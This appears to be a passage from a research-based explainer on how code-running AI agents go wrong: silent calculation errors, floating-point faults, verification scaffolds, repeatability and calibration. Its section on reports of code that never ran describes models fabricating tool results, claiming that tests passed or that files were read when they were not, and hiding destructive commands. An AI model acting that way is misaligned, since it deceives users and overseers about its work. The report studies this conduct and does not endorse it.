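| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 → 72.8 | 0.44 | 23.4 → 68.5 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.1 → 91.8 | 3.09 | 13.0 → 12.2 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9 → 96.9 | 1.20 | 19.3 → 52.7 |

The design exaggerates both the losses and the gains. Zeng and colleagues sorted the questions by the same scores that they then used as the baseline. A question that a model answered correctly by luck counted as easy, and its score would have fallen in a second round of attempts even without Python. Likewise, a question that a model missed through bad luck counted as hard, and its score would have risen. GPT-5.2 got nearly every easy question right on nearly every attempt, so few of those questions counted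 as easy because of luck, and most of its 4-point loss is probably real.

Gains on the hard questions may not offset losses on the easy ones, because few GSM8K questions are hard for strong models. For Gemini 3, the gains would offset the losses only if about 18 per cent of the questions were hard.

Part of GPT-5.2's loss probably came from the changed prompt or the mere presence of the tool, rather than from calls to it, as with Qwen3-30B-Thinking on BeyondAIME. GPT-5.2 averaged one call for every ten easy questions, so calls could account for the whole drop only if nearly half of the attempts with a call had failed because of them. Access to a tool can also lower accuracy on harder questions, as GPT-5.4's drop on Omni-MATH showed.

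When models reason poorly in text, access to a tool usually raises accuracy by a wide margin. *MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on combinatorial problems, which require finding an arrangement that satisfies a set of constraints. Claude 4.6 Sonnet solved 18.5 per cent of them in text and 70.5 per cent with Python. Other models gained much less, and the ranking changed. The models that gained most could turn the constraints into a program that searched for a solution. GPT-4o lacked this skill when told to write code for the Game of 24.

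The developers' own tables leave open whether the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, still lose accuracy on easy problems.

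## Where do wrong answers from code-executing agents come from?

Many wrong answers come from code that runs without an error message. The model picks the wrong rows, joins two tables incorrectly or uses the wrong formula, so the answer is wrong even though the interpreter's arithmetic is correct. In one audit of failed data-analysis runs, about 70 per cent gave a wrong answer without an error message. Model outputs also sometimes include results from code that never ran, or describe checks that were never made.

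### What can go wrong in a run

The table follows a run from the data to the final answer. Several cases use pandas, the standard Python library for tables.

| Part of the run | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | Revenue figures load as text, and the code looks for the largest | Python compares text character by character, so "98.1" ranks above "412.7" |
| Scope | The total includes a division that the question excludes | The total is too high |
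| Formula | The user wants annual growth, but the code calculates growth over all four years | 58.78 per cent instead of 12.25 |
| Units and scale | Revenue is in millions for 2021 (412.7) and in thousands for 2025 (655,300) | The ratio is 1,000 times too large |
| Joins | A customer appears twice in the address table that the code joins to the sales table | That customer's sales count twice |
| Missing values | Monthly sales are 10, blank and 20, and the blank means zero | pandas skips the blank and gives an average of 15 instead of 10 |
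| Floating-point precision | The code calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ with decimal numbers | 0 instead of 1 |
| Execution limits | The code prints a table of 500 rows, and the model counts the rows it sees | By default, pandas prints only 10 of them |
| Leftover variables | `years` is still 4 from an earlier question, but the new company's revenue doubled over ten years | 18.9 per cent a year instead of 7.2 |
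| Repeated repairs | The entry "1,204.5" keeps crashing the code, so the model tells pandas to treat unreadable entries as missing | The crash stops, and the total omits that entry |
| Reporting | The code prints 0.1225, and the model writes "0.12 per cent" | The answer is about 100 times too small |

None of these cases ends with an error message, but other failures are easier to notice. Python raises an error if the code refers to a column that doesn't exist, and a program that runs too long hits the time limit. Repeated repairs can use up all the turns and leave the user with no answer. These failures are in addition to the protocol cost.

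### Why error messages miss a wrong period count

In the earlier growth-rate example, revenue rose from 412.7 in 2021 to 655.3 in 2025. A model could easily count the five calendar years instead of the four yearly steps between them:

```python
years = len([2021, 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025])
growth = (655.3 / 412.7) ** (1 / years) - 1
print(f"{growth:.2%}")
```

The program takes a fifth root instead of a fourth, so it returns `9.69%` instead of `12.25%`. Python raises an error only when it cannot carry out an instruction, and both roots are valid operations. The interpreter cannot check the number of years because it receives only the program, not the question. A crash would show the model that something is wrong and usually which line caused it, but a plausible percentage does not prompt the model to recheck the program.

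Experiments on repair show the same limit. On M3ToolEval, the benchmark from the CodeAct paper, LeVine and colleagues compared a single attempt with Self-Debug, which runs the code and revises it for up to five rounds. Average success across seven models rose from 62 to 74 per cent. In practice, only crashes triggered a revision, so programs that ran and returned a wrong answer were not revised.

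A model could still notice from the output that something is wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested this by secretly changing one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester in a weather request. The agent then received a valid result for the wrong city. In runs where every call executed without errors, 71.0 per cent of answers were wrong, compared with 26.3 per cent for the same tasks without the change. Across all runs, 286 answers went from right to wrong, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The seven models tested were old by 2026 standards and called simulated tools instead of writing Python, so newer agents may recover more often.

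### Floating-point faults

Python normally stores a decimal number in binary with about 16 significant digits. That is ample for a growth rate, but some calculations lose most of those digits. In a problem called cancellation, subtracting two nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves mainly rounding error. Exact comparisons are also risky because 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly equal to 0.3 in Python. A filter for values equal to 0.3 would miss a row whose value was calculated as 0.1 + 0.2.

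Whether a fault such as division by zero causes an error message depends on the software. Plain Python stops with an error, but pandas returns infinity and continues.

Models can find many of these faults by reading code. Taldir, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification*, gave 17 models 90 short C programs with 1,130 sets of inputs. The models had to identify cancellation, unsafe comparisons, division by zero, overflow (a number too large to store), underflow (a number too close to zero to store at full precision) and invalid results such as the square root of −1. The score, F1, counts both missed faults and false alarms:

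$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of faults correctly identified, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of missed faults. A perfect score is 1. The best recent models scored above 0.90 overall. The average score across all 17 models was 0.83 for division by zero but only 0.65 for underflow and 0.61 for cancellation.

The low score for cancellation partly reflects the answer key, which counts a cancellation as a fault even if it does not affect the program's output. Scores also depended on the prompt. One that defined each fault and asked for an explanation raised Qwen 3 32B's score from 0.67 to 0.89. An agent's model doesn't normally get such a prompt, so it may miss faults in its own code that it could identify if asked.

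### The RADAR audit

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted silent errors in DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that already checks its plan repeatedly against its code and results. The agent attempted 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: 104 from KramaBench that draw on large collections of mixed files, 500 data-science tasks from DA-Code, and 450 tasks on financial data from DABStep.

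DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these runs, or 69.8 per cent, it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no failure. Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error to one of five categories:

- **Wrong scope or selection**, such as using the wrong rows or files.
- **Wrong transformation**, such as a faulty join.
- **Wrong calculation**, which would include the miscounted years.
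- **Wrong output**, such as an answer in the wrong form.
- **Fabricated or unsupported data.**

In one task, the agent had to show two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the two tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced 25 rows instead of five. In another run, the agent used a join that keeps only rows with a match in both tables, which dropped a whole year of data.

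Yan and colleagues then built RADAR, a scaffold that checks individual steps of an analysis. The model submits operations such as loading a table, listing a column's values or running a query in SQL, the standard database language. The model must name the tables each operation uses. RADAR records what the operation reveals about those tables, including column names, row counts and values, and checks later queries against these records.

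RADAR can reject a query before it runs. If a query combines two tables of several rows without a pairing rule, as in the ranking task, RADAR prompts the model to add a rule or confirm that the query should produce every combination of rows. It also rejects column names that aren't in the inputs. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the model the column's actual values.

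That last check is safe only if RADAR has seen every value in the column, because a value missing from a preview may appear further down. RADAR therefore requires a complete list:

$$\text{complete} \iff 0 < d \le \tau \ \text{ and } \ |L| = |\mathrm{set}(L)| = d$$

Here *d* is the number of distinct values in the column, *L* is the list RADAR has recorded, and *τ* is the maximum length of a list it will collect. The second condition means the list has *d* entries and no duplicates. If the list is incomplete, RADAR skips the check and lets the query run.

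If a query returns no rows, RADAR also inspects the filter values and the columns used for matching and sends its findings to the model, which decides whether an empty result makes sense. Before accepting a final answer, RADAR checks that the answer has the declared type, such as a number or a table.

The table compares the two agents, both using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The percentages are shares of the tasks for which the agent delivered an answer.

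| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No answer delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent-error rate | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |

Silent errors fell by 116, or 28.6 per cent. Judging by the percentages, about 80 of these were transformation errors and only about ten were scope errors. This fits how the checks work, since a missing pairing rule is visible in the query itself, but a query for the wrong year looks just like one for the right year. Similarly, a filter for "USA" passes even if the question is about Canada. The miscounted years would also pass, because nothing in the tables conflicts with taking a fifth root.

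The checks also account for only part of the improvement. RADAR begins by searching the files for relevant evidence and recording where each item came from. Without this search, it made 409 silent errors, about as many as DS-STAR. With the search but without the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, it made 377. Checks on the model's queries can't help much unless the model has the right data.

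Accuracy also rose, from 32.9 to 52.4 per cent on DABStep and from 46.4 to 52.9 per cent on DA-Code. But on DABStep's 72 easy tasks it fell from 86.1 to 80.6 per cent, a difference of about four tasks. The audit covers only runs that scored zero, so it misses errors in answers that earned partial credit.

### Reports of code that never ran

A model can also claim to have run code that it never ran. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python, even though it had no code tool. When users questioned this, the model invented further details, such as a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code.

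Some newer models are much less likely to make something up when they lack a tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with prompts that call for a capability the model doesn't have. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 84.8 per cent of cases, compared with 26.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier Claude models often wrote fake tool calls and results, as if they had used a shell or database.

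The problem persisted into late 2026. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent for metal 3D printing that uses a separate numerical model as a tool for making predictions. When researchers asked the language model for predictions without giving it the tool, it wrote a fake tool call in 80.4 per cent of runs. In 17.5 per cent it also invented the result, in one case a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval.

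A more neutral prompt stopped the fake calls but not the invented numbers. When asked for model output, the language model still gave predictions, verdicts on defects or recommended settings in 90 per cent of its answers, and it never mentioned that no numerical model was available. A filter designed to catch fake calls and invented model values had blocked 82 per cent of the original answers but only 12 per cent of these.

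The scaffold can also cause fabrication. Gurram found that 13 mostly older models reported tool results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5 per cent of runs. In most of the cases in the commercial models, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the scaffold accepted the answer without running the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 per cent of runs with this scaffold and in 93.5 per cent through its built-in tool-calling format. In the CodeAct loop, the equivalent mistake would be to let the model keep writing after its code instead of stopping it to run the code.

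Models also invent values when a tool runs but returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that always failed. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a false answer under the main prompt. When the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, the model answered dishonestly 45.3 per cent of the time, mostly by presenting an invented or unusable value as the answer. A model could also invent a value when a Python program catches its own error and prints an empty result.

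Sethi and colleagues reduced the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent by prompting the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. Of 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse. The change works because it gives the model an explicit alternative to answering. But it helps only when the model can detect that the value is unusable, and the value 9.69 per cent looks usable.

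### Overstated claims about real work

Agents with a working interpreter seem to overstate what they have checked more often than they invent whole runs. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents marked their work as verified without a relevant check after the last change in 22 of 510 runs under one set-up and 32 of 510 under another (about 4 and 6 per cent). *AgentSWE* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with records of their work. Four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents claimed that code worked or had passed checks, although its final version had never run.

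How often coding agents misreport their work differs between products. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files while saying almost nothing about it. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did at least one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two. Most of the 14 configurations tested never did any of them.

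Looser definitions give much higher rates. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69.3 per cent overstated success. One agent said that its change would create the missing database tables, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. The agent did edit the code, so this differs from claiming to have run code that it never ran.

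Agents also claim to have read files that they never opened, which can make a total drawn from those files wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files small enough to fit in their context. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Claude Fable 5 read something from every file in 47 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 39. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The study covered reviews of documents and code, but an agent that totals twelve monthly reports after opening only ten would make the same mistake.

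Comparing the report with the record of the run can catch such claims, but a crude comparison does not work. Gurram tested a rule that withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no observation. The rule withheld 62 answers from GPT-4o-mini. In runs without the rule, only 24 per cent of the matching answers were wrong, compared with 56 per cent of all answers. The rule often treated list numbers and parts of dates as invented results. Yang and colleagues got better results by telling GPT-6 Astra to match each claim to evidence in the record. It scored 93.06 per cent on a balanced version of F1, about 13 points more than the same model did when given a one-line request to find false claims. Even a perfect check of this kind would accept an accurate report of a wrong calculation.

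### Unit checks, recomputation and review

A unit check attaches a unit to each number and raises an error when code combines incompatible ones, such as dollars and years. It can also convert thousands to millions before a division if the file labels them correctly. Unit checks turn some silent errors into error messages, which models are good at using. But four years and five years have the same unit, so a growth rate computed over the wrong number of years would pass. The case for unit checks rests mainly on this reasoning. The RADAR audit does not count unit errors separately, so it can't show how many the checks would prevent.

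Recomputing the answer by another method can catch the wrong growth rate. If revenue starts at 412.7 and grows by 9.69 per cent a year for four years, it reaches about 597, not 655.3. But if the model again counts five yearly steps instead of four, it will apply the rate five times, get 655.3 and accept the answer. A second calculation helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistaken assumption, and some mistakes recur on every run.

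Comparing a text answer with a code answer helped GPT-4o in tests by Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, where the two methods had different weaknesses. An agent that reviews its own plan with the same model and the same reading of the question may miss the same error each time, which could be why so many silent errors got past DS-STAR's repeated checks.

LeVine and colleagues propose RubricRefine, a method for reviewing code before it runs. The model first writes a list of checks from the task and the tools' documentation. The checks cover whether the program uses the right tools, calls them correctly, takes its values from the task or an earlier result, and produces output in the required form. The model then scores its own program against the list and revises it for up to five rounds before running it once.

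In one travel task, the program passed "-pool" to a hotel-booking tool to exclude hotels with a pool. The tool did not support exclusions, but it would have accepted the text without an error. The review caught the mistake, and the model revised the program to filter the hotels afterwards.

This review raised average success on M3ToolEval to 86 per cent, compared with 62 for a single attempt and 74 for Self-Debug. Free-form self-criticism reached only 64 per cent, so most of the gain came from the specific list of checks. Success was almost as high when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own programs (85.2 per cent) as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed them (86.1 per cent).

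The gains came mainly from tasks that require passing results between several tools. On travel planning, the four OpenAI models gained 41 to 48 points. On a trading task that consisted mostly of arithmetic, their scores changed by −1 to +2 points, although the other three models gained 11 to 27. None of the four kinds of check tests whether a formula suits the question, so a program that uses the wrong number of years could pass them all.

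A review can also introduce errors if the documentation is wrong. LeVine and colleagues replaced the tools' input names in the documentation with incorrect ones. GPT-4o's success fell to 60.0 per cent without the review and to 42.1 per cent with it, because the model rewrote correct calls to match the false names. Shortening the descriptions lowered both scores, but the score with the review was still about 20 points higher.

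## Are the answers more repeatable?

Running code usually makes answers more repeatable, but not enough for a user to rely on a single run. In E-Bench, running code raised the share of tasks solved on all three attempts for eleven of twelve models. The same program gives the same output when run on the same data, but the model may write a different program each time. Some mistakes recur on every run, so matching answers can still be wrong.

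### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

Consistency is how far an agent's results stay the same across repeated runs, and it cannot be inferred from accuracy. Calibration is how well an agent's confidence matches its correctness, so a well-calibrated agent is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. An agent that always counts five years instead of four in the growth-rate example is consistent but always wrong. If it also reports 95 per cent confidence, it is badly calibrated.

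As an earlier example showed, agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in pass^3. If an agent solves task *t* with probability *pₜ* on each independent attempt, then over *T* tasks:

$$\text{pass}^3 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^3$$

An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent. An agent that always solves half the tasks and solves the other half 60 per cent of the time also has an accuracy of 80 per cent, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.6³)/2, or 60.8 per cent.

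Pass^3 counts only successes, so it can't distinguish a task that always fails from one that fails unpredictably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2*pₜ* − 1)², where *pₜ* is the success rate on task *t*. This term is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

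| Pattern | Accuracy | pass@3 | pass^3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% | 0.36 |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 60% of the time | 80% | 96.8% | 60.8% | 0.52 |
| Four fifths always succeed, one fifth always fail | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |

With the first pattern, any answer may be wrong, but retrying nearly always produces a correct one, which helps only if the user can recognise it. With the second, the user can safely delegate half the tasks, if they know which half, and needs to check the rest. With the third, retrying doesn't help, and the user has to find another way to do the tasks that always fail.

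### A new program on each run

The growth-rate program prints 12.25 per cent every time it runs. But if a user asks the question again, the model may write a program that counts five years and prints 9.69 per cent. A user who needs the same calculation every month can avoid this by checking the program once, saving it and running it on each month's data.

Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, does not make its answers fully repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where possible and ran each task five times. Results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One of the two benchmarks let agents run code,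 but it also involved browsing the web, so the variation did not come only from calculation.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) studied this variation in a data analysis. They gave six models twelve years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to work out how often departments reappointed people and whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. The researchers ran each combination of model, prompt and temperature ten times, for 480 attempts in all.

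The estimates formed clusters, and the estimated relationship was positive in some runs and negative in others. In most runs it was not statistically significant, which matched a human analyst's finding, but a few runs could have led to the opposite conclusion. The differences came mainly from how the programs prepared the data, such as how they ordered records with the same date and whether they kept records with no department name. The instructions left such choices open, so different answers were not necessarily wrong.

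*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports that the range of estimates across a model's runs broadly followed the range among human analysts who reanalysed the same studies.

Cui and Alexander's models wrote code without seeing the results, so letting them run and revise it could have prevented some failures. When Gemini Flash 3 had to write a separate script for each step, all its runs stopped at the second step because of a wrong file path. Seeing the error message would probably have been enough for it to correct the path.

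Answers to harder tasks can vary even more. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked GPT-4o each of 41 university data science questions 100 times. On medium-difficulty charting tasks and hard prediction tasks, its scores were split almost evenly between full marks and failure. GPT-4o is an old model, and the study did not compare its answers with answers worked out in text.

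Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, asked four models each question ten times, using either chain of thought or PAL's single-program method, and measured how widely the ten answers were spread. Programs gave more consistent answers than chain of thought in nine of ten comparisons for the two OpenAI models, but in only six of ten for the two Llama 2 models.

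### Repeated runs in engineering

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested whether a model is more reliable when it runs and revises its code than when it writes the code once. The 17 tasks involve the finite element method, which predicts how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving equations that connect them. The model had to write a Python function whose results matched those of a reference program on every test input.

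Six models attempted each task five times in each of three set-ups, giving 102 combinations of model and task. In the single-pass set-up, the model wrote its code without running it. SimpleAgent added a basic loop for running Python and submitting an answer, while OpenHands also provided a command line, a file editor and a web browser. The table shows how the number of successes out of five changed from the single-pass result.

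| Change | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Newly solved (from none to at least one) | 10 | 9 |
| Improved (from at least one to more) | 31 | 22 |
| Unchanged | 49 | 53 |
| Degraded (fewer, but at least one) | 11 | 13 |
| Lost (from at least one to none) | 1 | 5 |

With only five attempts, some changes are bound to happen by chance. If a loop made no difference, increases and decreases should be about equally common. SimpleAgent produced 41 increases and 12 decreases, a split that is very unlikely to arise by chance. OpenHands produced 31 increases and 18 decreases, which could be chance.

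The gains also depended on the model. The next table gives each model's pass^3 in a single pass and its change in percentage points with each loop.

| Model | Single-pass pass^3 | Change with SimpleAgent | Change with OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14% | +39 | +13 |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | +14 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52% | +12 | +20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | +11 | +13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | −1 | −1 |
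| GLM-5.2 | 43% | −2 | 0 |

A loop can help a model solve more tasks without making it more reliable. With SimpleAgent, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass@3 rose from 70.6 to 80.6 per cent, but its pass^3 hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 newly solved one task, but in only two of five attempts.

Some losses came from runs that hit their token or time limits. Kimi K3 solved one task on all five single-pass attempts but reached the two-million-token limit on all five attempts with OpenHands. Across all models, 83 of 510 OpenHands runs hit a limit, compared with nine of 510 SimpleAgent runs. But Luna went from five successes to none on another task even though it submitted an answer every time.

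### Wrong in the same way every time

Mehta's *Confident and Wrong* (2026) studies repeated failures in software repair, not numerical questions. Four models each tried five times to fix each of 50 bugs. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run, but only 44 per cent of its fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, it submitted five fixes and all five failed. The same happened on 33 bugs for Llama 4, seven for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and four for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

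The failed fixes often repeated the same misunderstanding. One bug report described software that silently converted data to another type when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but Claude kept it and added a warning in all five runs. GPT-5 misread the report in the same way and also failed all five times.

Mehta found that a model's repeated wrong fixes for the same bug resembled each other much more than fixes for unrelated bugs did, though the repeated fixes were not exact copies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the textual overlap between GPT-5's repeated wrong fixes averaged 0.27, compared with 0.01 for unrelated ones. Some resemblance is inevitable because fixes for the same bug usually change the same part of the program.

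Asking the models to state their understanding of the bug before editing made little difference. GPT-5's success rate rose from 44.4 to 46.0 per cent and Claude's fell from 65.2 to 64.8. Numerical agents may repeat their mistakes more or less often than these models did, but they can also repeat a misreading when they write a formula.

### Why a majority vote misses a shared error

A common way to use repeated runs is to choose the most frequent answer, which works when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model calculating in text is right on 30 per cent of its runs and makes a different mistake on each of the others. In eleven runs, the right answer will typically appear about three times and each wrong answer once, so the most frequent answer will be the right one.

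Majority voting lowers accuracy when most runs share the same formulation error. Suppose the model instead counts five years on 70 per cent of its runs and makes no other mistake. Every program with that error prints 9.69 per cent. A single run is right 30 per cent of the time, but a majority of three is right only 21.6 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 8 per cent. More runs make the wrong answer look more certain because voting only counts how often each answer occurs and doesn't test whether the formula fits the question.

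An interpreter removes many of the slips that vary from run to run, but it does not correct a misreading of the problem that the runs share, so the remaining wrong answers may be more likely to agree. Voting can still help when programs fail in different ways. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) reports significant gains from running several candidate programs and using agreement between their outputs to choose one.

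Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers coincide when models reason in text. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models eight times per question on five benchmarks, with extended reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On MATH-500, for example, the chance rose from 38 to 51 per cent for the smaller model.

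Voting still removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, for both reasoning models and others. Giving more weight to answers a model seemed more confident in was no better than a plain vote. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark showed a significant improvement over a plain vote after correction for the number of tests.

Disagreement between programs is more informative than agreement, because if a question has one correct answer and two programs return different ones, at least one program is wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes an existing measure based on this idea, the probability that two independently written programs give different outputs for the same input. The measure needs no answer key, but it is zero if every program contains the same error.

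Using another model can expose a mistake that only one model makes, and Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis with models from at least two providers. But different models can also misread a problem in the same way. For seven bugs in Mehta's study, at least three of the four models submitted wrong fixes on all five runs.

Tests that an agent writes for its own code have the same weakness. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong submissions from the two loops and found that in 28.5 per cent the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the code. In one case, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of the material and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results. The code passed its own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

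Hamdi and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra write the code and Claude Fable 5.1 write tests from the task description, without seeing the code. Together they reached a pass^3 of 88.8 per cent, compared with 68.8 for Astra and 79.4 for Fable when each wrote code in a single pass. Neither model was tested alone in a loop, so part of the gain may come from running and revising the code rather than from adding a second model.

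### Does confidence match correctness?

Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total number. If an agent is 90 per cent confident in every answer but right on only 70 per cent, the error is 0.2.

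Kabra and colleagues used agreement among the ten answers as the measure of confidence. Programs were better calibrated than chain of thought in 15 of 20 comparisons. For the two OpenAI models, programs reduced the calibration error on every dataset, by about half on average. On GSM8K with large numbers, for example, the error for text-davinci-003 fell from 0.15 to 0.07. The OpenAI models' greater accuracy with programs did not explain the whole improvement. For the Llama 2 models, programs did better in only five of ten comparisons. This measure has the same weakness as voting, because an error that appears in all ten programs receives 100 per cent confidence.

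A model can also output its confidence directly. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-3B with and without tools, using only questions that it got wrong in every set-up. On AIME 2024, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 97 per cent without tools, 92 per cent with Python, and 87 per cent after training to use Python. Access to web search made the model more confident in its wrong answers.

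Xuan and colleagues suggest that error messages from code warn a model that something is wrong, while a search nearly always returns something. But the model was still highly confident in answers that were all wrong, and a silent error produces no message. Rewarding accurate confidence during training reduced the calibration error from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024 problems. The model is very small, so these figures are weak evidence of how well larger models judge their own answers.

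Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. But on the benchmark where agents could run code, recent models were no better than earlier ones at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and some were worse. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

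## Does a correct answer found with code show sound reasoning?

A model that finds a correct answer with code may be unable to explain why the answer is right. In the main study of this problem, access to Python raised the accuracy of seven models by an average of 5.5 percentage points, while their written solutions became slightly less complete. The evidence that the models also reasoned less well is weaker, because a written solution can leave out steps that the model took.

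### One problem, two solutions

A problem from the 2017 Junior Balkan Mathematical Olympiad asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two numbers, plus the product of two others, equals the product of the remaining two. A short program can try every arrangement for each starting number *a* up to 1,000:

```python
from itertools import permutations

def works(a):
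    return any(p*q + r*s == t*u
               for p, q, r, s, t, u in permutations(range(a, a + 6)))

print([a for a in range(1, 1001) if works(a)])
```

The output is `[1, 2, 6]`. These starting numbers work because 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5, 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 7 and 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. The program also shows that no other starting number up to 1,000 works, but a larger one might.

A proof has to rule out all the larger numbers at once. A solution in Art of Problem Solving's *2017 JBMO Problems/Problem 1* does this by comparing sizes. The largest product of two numbers in the set is (*a* + 4)(*a* + 5), and the smallest possible sum of two products is *a*(*a* + 3) + (*a* + 1)(*a* + 2). The equation can therefore hold only if:

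$$a(a+3) + (a+1)(a+2) \le (a+4)(a+5)$$

This simplifies to (*a* + 3)(*a* − 6) ≤ 0, so *a* is at most 6. Only six sets remain, and a program can check them all. With the inequality, the search becomes part of a complete proof.

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved this problem without the inequality. It first worked by hand and found only the set that starts at 6, then wrote a script that found all three sets. It concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". Code helped the model reach the correct answer, but the model did not prove it.

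### Tool-induced myopia

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls this failure tool-induced myopia. The model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute, even though it calls the tool correctly and the code runs without errors. Using Python for a hard calculation does not count as myopia if the model also gives the derivation.

To study it, they built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 selected the problems from four existing collections, including 1,448 from Omni-MATH. When two of the researchers checked a sample, both agreed with about three quarters of GPT-5's selections, so some of the problems probably don't fit the description.

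Seven models attempted 1,000 of the problems with and without Python, and could decide for themselves when to run code. Besides accuracy, the researchers used three measures:

- Missing steps are the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks, according to GPT-5.
- In the pairwise comparison, GPT-5 read the same model's solutions with and without Python and chose the one with less serious errors.
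- The step score comes from a process reward model, a small model trained to judge individual steps of a solution.

These three measures cover only problems with correct final answers. The table shows the results as percentages, first without Python and then with it. The pairwise column gives the share of comparisons that the solution with Python won.

| Model | Accuracy | Missing steps | Pairwise wins with Python | Step score |
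|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
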